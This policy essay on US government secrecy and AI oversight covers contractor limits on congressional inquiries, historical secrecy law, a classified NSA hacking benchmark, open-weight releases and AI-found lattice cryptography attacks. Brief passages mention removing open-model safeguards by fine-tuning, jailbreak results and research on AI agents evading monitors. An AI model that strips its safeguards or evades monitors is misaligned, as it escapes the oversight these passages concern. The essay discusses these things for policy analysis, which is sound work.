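Trump has moved to limit congressional oversight before Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. On 20 November he ordered federal contractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries and withhold communications it considers privileged. Those that refuse could lose their contracts and future federal work. Four days earlier, the White House counsel had told agencies not to agree to appear before Congress without approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026).

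Several frontier developers are federal contractors. Under the order, if a congressional committee asked OpenAI what government testers had found in one of its models, the company would have to tell the White House before replying. The order covers requests about a contractor's work or communications with the executive branch, so a question about internal research might fall outside it. A developer without federal contracts or subcontracts could answer without telling the White House first, so Congress has the least direct access to the companies that work most closely with the government.

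The order may not survive a legal challenge. In 1957, the Supreme Court recognised Congress's power to investigate waste and corruption, and a contractor that withholds subpoenaed information without a valid claim of privilege risks contempt proceedings. But IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* points out that no court has yet ruled on the order, and that companies may obey it in the meantime to protect their contracts.

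In 1971 a federal appeals court corrected a promoter, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The court found that the agency's reluctant approach to environmental reviews made "a mockery" of the law, and the AEC had to rewrite its rules. Local citizens had been able to bring the case, over a planned nuclear plant on Chesapeake Bay, because the AEC had published the rules they objected to.

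## Secrecy, security review and open research

The Atomic Energy Commission published rules that citizens could challenge in court, but it also enforced the strictest secrecy law in American science. A government that oversees AI has good reasons to keep some things secret, since a full account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. But outsiders need to see what officials based a decision on in order to correct it.

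### The legal tools

US officials have five main ways to restrict research.

| Tool | What it covers | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Officials declassify it, sometimes after an outsider asks for a review |
| The "born secret" rule | Nuclear weapons design and related data, whoever works it out | The government declassifies it |
| Patent secrecy order | An invention in a patent application | The order lapses after a year unless officials renew it, and the inventor can appeal or claim compensation |
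| Review before publication | Writing by people who signed a secrecy agreement | The author can appeal to the agency, then sue |
| Export licence | Controlled technology that goes abroad or to a foreign national | Published work and fundamental research are exempt |

The NSA can classify its own hacking benchmark, but it normally can't classify a theorem that a company's model proves on the company's computers, because the government neither owns nor controls the work. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, treats nuclear weapons design data as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government file. Congress has never passed a similar rule for AI or mathematics.

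Patent secrecy orders can also apply to private inventors. Under a 1951 law, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and it must order an invention kept secret if one of them concludes that publication would harm national security. Roughly 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s. An inventor who violates one risks two years in prison, but an AI company can avoid such orders by not applying for a patent.

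Review before publication depends on an author's agreement to submit work for it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, broke his agreement by publishing a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency first. The government didn't claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his earnings from the book because of the breach.

Export law exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code, and held that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the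 government relaxed the rules before the court could issue a new decision.

### The 1985 directive

In August 1982, days before an optics conference in San Diego, the Pentagon objected to unclassified papers on the program, and scientists withdrew more than 100 of them. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American research at open meetings. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that months of such disputes would do more harm than leaks from universities, which it thought were a small part of the problem.

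President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. Its core rule is that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the government should classify the research. If the research is not classified, officials may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it unless a statute allows them to.

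The directive protects researchers from vague demands to be careful with work that nobody has classified. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in November 2001, when officials were under pressure to restrict more research after the September 11 attacks. A university team that studies jailbreaks with a federal grant can still rely on the directive.

Most frontier AI research gets no such protection, because companies pay for it and the directive excludes proprietary work. The directive also provides little guidance on a finding that should stay private for three months while someone fixes a flaw, because under it officials mainly choose between classifying research and leaving it alone.

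### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from published articles, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his account to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. After a draft reached the Energy Department, the department said parts of it were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to rewrite them, but the magazine refused.

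On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication, and on 26 March he issued a longer injunction. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which was a greater harm than the damage that wrongly blocking it would do to press freedom.

The information became public anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with similar detail that officials had mistakenly released to the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, an amateur who collected documents on nuclear weapons, then set out the main ideas in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

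The government had held Morland's article back for just over six months. No public evidence shows that any country used it to build a hydrogen bomb, though a government that had done so would be unlikely to announce it. Knowing the principle is not enough to build one, because a state also needs nuclear material, specialised factories and a working atomic bomb. Publication made the argument about secrecy better informed, but no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland had got the main ideas right, which readers might otherwise have doubted.

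### The NSA and the cryptographers

Governments did most of the serious research on codes until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical version that relies on how hard it is to split a huge number into its prime factors.

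In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break arms-export law by discussing cryptography at international meetings. The NSA said he had written as a private citizen. Stanford's lawyers worried about the legal risk to students, so Hellman presented two students' papers himself that October. MIT held back the RSA paper until December before mailing it to thousands of *Scientific American* readers who had asked for it.

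Officials then tried patent secrecy orders. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received one covering an encryption device he had designed. His university's chancellor protested, and the government lifted the order within about two months. A group of inventors in Seattle waited about six months for permission to talk about their voice scrambler.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary censorship would damage the field.

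The agency seldom objected to papers, but in 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish one by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software. Somebody gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Voluntary review could delay publication only while everyone with a copy cooperated.

Longer secrecy can let others develop the same idea and put it to use first, as happened in Britain. James Ellis, of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, by which time the version developed at MIT was protecting online shopping and banking.

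The NSA's fears had some basis, since strong encryption spread to criminals and foreign governments as well as shops, and it made some spying harder. But open research also produced experts who could check the government's work. Outside cryptographers warned about the suspected back door in the NSA's random-number method.

### The classified benchmark and the missing reports

Outsiders can't check the NSA's classified test of hacking skill under Executive Order 14409 for errors. A benchmark can mislead without anyone intending it. For example, a faulty file might make one task impossible, and an answer posted online might make another too easy. When UK AISI published its hardest cyber test, it disclosed a setup error that had given the models extra access, so readers could discount the result. A developer whose model crosses the NSA's threshold can't allow for such errors.

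The Federation of American Scientists proposes that outside assessors check the benchmark's standards in a process modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. It accepts that this would take extra time and money but considers this manageable. If officials ever release the framework for companies, it could explain how such a review works without revealing any of the benchmark's tasks.

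The NSA has a good reason to hide the tasks, because developers could train on them. It has less reason to hide how many there are, how often human experts solve them and how much a model's score varies between runs.

CAISSI's silence is harder to justify. Its latest known public evaluation, of Kimi K3, appeared in July 2026. ABC News reported that in August Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By November the White House hadn't answered specific questions about the centre. Officials may have stopped publication for security reasons or to avoid embarrassing American companies. The centre may also have been unable to get anyone to approve its reports, because it had a temporary head and the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

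The centre still publishes some documents, such as October's incident-response practices, but not reports with results for particular models. Such reports needn't help attackers much. The centre's 2025 jailbreak figures for DeepSeek were useful to buyers and gave hackers little new information. Security might explain why officials would remove a few pages from these reports, but not why they would publish none of them.

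### Rules that exclude foreign researchers

Secrecy also limits who can do the research. People who work with classified information need a clearance, which the US government normally gives only to its own citizens. Under the deemed-export rule, a university may need a licence before a foreign student can use controlled technology. The June order briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's newest models.

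The exemption for fundamental research usually spares universities from export controls, but they can lose it through the terms of a contract. Suppose a defence agency funds a laboratory to study how AI agents evade monitors, and the contract lets the agency veto publication. That veto is a security restriction, so the results may no longer count as fundamental research. If the project uses controlled technology, the university may then have to apply for licences or exclude some of its students from the work.

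Supporters of nationality rules point out that foreign intelligence services recruit researchers and can threaten their families at home. That danger is real, and such rules are quick to apply, but they are imprecise. Citizens can spy too, and a country that shuts out foreigners loses some of the people most able to find its mistakes, such as Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographer who co-invented RSA.

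In January 1987 the US patent office, acting for the Army, put a secrecy order on a method he and two Israeli colleagues had invented for proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had done the work in Israel and already presented it at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days of learning this, reportedly with the NSA's help.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up control of the model. Users can remove the safeguards with a little further training and run the model on private machines, where no company keeps logs for an investigator to read. If officials later discover that the model can help someone make a pathogen, they can ask websites to stop hosting it, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

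The Commerce Department couldn't easily repeat its order against Fable 5, because export rules exempt widely available software. It could try to act before publication, but it would then have to defend a restraint on publishing in court.

Open weights make it much easier for outsiders to examine a model. CAISI needed no agreement to test DeepSeek's models, and a university needs none either. Researchers can look inside an open model, retrain it and publish what they find without worrying that the developer will end their access. But if officials find a problem in an open model, there is almost nobody they can order to fix it. They can order the company behind a closed model to fix a problem, though they may struggle to find out about it.

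A staged release would keep some of both advantages. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers for, say, three months. Outside testers would get the weights under contract and try to remove the safeguards, as criminals would after publication. If the testers found nothing alarming, the developer would publish the weights. The developer would lose some of its lead over competitors, and Chinese developers would have no duty to follow the same process.

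Officials can also use closed models as an early warning. Leading Chinese open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a closed model's test results give a rough idea of the hacking abilities anyone will be able to download later that year. Defenders can use those results to prepare, even if no law can stop the open models from being released.

### Two disclosures in one week

A mathematical discovery can't be taken back once it is public. Around the start of December 2026, the public received full details of one set of AI-made discoveries about cryptography, but only a warning about others.

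Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one would break RSA and the other older public-key methods. NIST has therefore approved post-quantum methods, which should withstand them. Two of these methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM sets up encrypted connections, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which show who sent a message or released a piece of software.

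On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, containing results from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, which both standards use. Anthropic had given the results to the US government in advance, and on 16 November had shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent group of 21 cryptographers.

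CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack matters in theory but not yet in practice. The structured lattices consist of components of size n. If the number of components stays the same, the attack's cost grows roughly as n raised to the power log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. Leaving out all constants, here is what happens when n doubles from 256 to 512:

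- exponential growth, 2ⁿ: from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹²
- growth as n^(log₂ n): from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹

Because of the constants, though, CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. If a computer had performed a billion billion operations a second since the beginning of the universe, its total would have only 36 digits. Stronger versions of the standards also add components while keeping n at 256, so the improvement doesn't apply to them directly. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether such improvements will ever threaten real systems.

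Other experts could check the results quickly because they had the papers. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, published its researchers' analysis the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

In the two weeks before publication, rumours spread after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about a coming breakthrough and an Anthropic engineer posted a link to CIRG's website. Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, reassured people that Bitcoin and Ethereum were safe. In The Block's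 *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asks why Anthropic left that to "random folks like me". A short announcement that no deployed system was at risk would have prevented much of the trouble without disclosing anything sensitive.

### The statement of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic published, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement. In the version on the NSA website, they disclosed that American companies had reported discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a narrow threat now or a widespread one later.

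The agencies didn't name the companies or the affected systems, describe the method, or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. They also didn't promise to publish the details later. The Paypers, a payments news site, notes that banks got no timetable or technical requirements, although the agencies listed financial services among the critical sectors. The agencies did promise to give providers of critical infrastructure the information they need to upgrade.

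In a separate announcement the same day, the NSA more bluntly called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, in its guidance, the NSA tells these operators to find and remove several older cryptographic methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap where they can't yet upgrade.

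The guidance doesn't reveal which methods the companies have weakened. All the methods on the removal list already lacked approval for national security systems, so the NSA could have drawn up the same list without any new discovery. This is clever drafting if the aim is to get people to act without helping attackers, but a hospital with money to replace one system this year still doesn't know which to choose.

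At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice attack. A US official said they meant a different discovery but wouldn't name the companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. This account is plausible, because the NSA is telling people to adopt the lattice standards and would be unlikely to do so in response to a weakness in them.

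Some companies know more than the public. Eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cloudflare, backed the government's advice in a joint statement. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something." He added that it was a big deal and that the company couldn't give all the details yet. Briefing Cloudflare early makes sense because it can protect many websites at once, but it means smaller competitors have to wait.

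There is no sign that the government ordered anyone to stay quiet. It probably couldn't have classified mathematics that companies produced on their own machines, and the agencies describe the disclosures as cooperation. Like the government's access to unreleased models, the secrecy therefore seems voluntary, and any one company or employee could end it by publishing.

Hours before Anthropic's papers came out, Democratic Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies, MeriTalk reports. They needed the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee to call the briefing. Democrats will control the committee from January.

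### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

The NSA warned, in an announcement quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it once they have the means. If a working attack became public tomorrow, these adversaries could read years of stored messages, and no later upgrade could protect those messages.

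Mathematics is also harder to contain than weapons design. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* points out that the Soviet Union got the design of the atomic bomb through spies and still needed four years to build one. Someone who learns a fast way to break a code can use it almost at once. That is a strong reason to keep a practical attack secret, but the secret may not last, because thieves would need to steal only a short document and another laboratory with a similar model might find the same method independently.

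Cryptographers who favour openness argue that people can trust a code only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. CIRG therefore wants AI companies to report which attacks they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they put in. If companies announce only their successful attacks, outsiders can't tell whether the other codes are strong or untested. Chris Peikert, a CIRG member, also wants academic cryptographers to have access to the strongest models and enough computing time to use them. He wrote in an article quoted in Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* that the present uncertainty "does real damage" because it could drive people away from sound codes.

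An earlier case supports him. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks that Anthropic's Mythos model produced and the company published on 28 July. One was on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, before anyone had built important systems on it. The other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. Coin Insider reports that the model took about a week to develop the AES attack, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was right. A secret result gets fewer checks, so the government could push the whole country into an expensive upgrade because of an error that nobody caught.

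### Where delay, redaction and outside review can help

Most of what the NSA and cryptographers want is compatible. The NSA mainly needs people to upgrade, and a warning is enough for that. Cryptographers can accept a few weeks' delay, and CIRG welcomed the way Anthropic had handled its results. The NSA and cryptographers conflict over publishing the method behind a practical attack on a code that people can't replace quickly.

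Delaying publication works well for ordinary software flaws. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and most users get the fix automatically. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes much longer. Under the administration's June plan, federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up encrypted connections, until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 to convert the rest. Anyone who waited until 2035 to publish a discovery would have to keep it secret for about nine years. GCHQ kept a discovery secret for longer, but it wasn't competing with several companies using machines to look for the same thing.

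If an attack is practical, the companies and the government could instead publish everything except the method. They would name the code and the key size and estimate the resources an attack would require, so defenders would know what to replace first. This would also tell attackers where to look, as the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* did, but attackers already have strong reasons to study the codes that protect banks.

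An outside cryptographer could check the company's claim that its attack works by creating a fresh key, encrypting a random message and challenging the company to read it. RSA's inventors set a similar public puzzle in 1977, and hundreds of volunteers with networked computers solved it in 1994. A company couldn't pass this test with an attack as slow as the one on lattices, but it could safely publish such an attack in full.

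The difficult cases lie in between, such as an attack that might cost a billion dollars to run, too much for a demonstration but not for a government. The company could show that the attack works on smaller keys, and reviewers could then judge whether it would work on full-sized ones. CIRG is a promising start because its members, unlike the NSA's reviewers in the 1980s, don't work for an agency that also breaks codes. But Anthropic decided which members saw the results and when. Reviewers would be more independent if they could publish their conclusion, without the attack method, on a date fixed in advance.

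Reviewers with security clearances suit the NSA's benchmark better, since officials won't show its tasks to anyone else. They could look for broken tasks and then publish a page on whether the test measures what it should. However, the clearance rules would exclude most foreign experts, and reviewers might be allowed to report a serious fault only to Congress, in closed session. CAISI could publish its missing reports without any of these arrangements. It could release its scores, the number of runs and the test conditions, and leave out the prompts that defeated the safeguards, as UK AISI does.

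Anything officials withhold should have an expiry date, so that they have to justify the secrecy again. Patent secrecy orders already expire after a year unless an agency renews them, but thousands are still in force, which suggests that renewing one isn't very hard.
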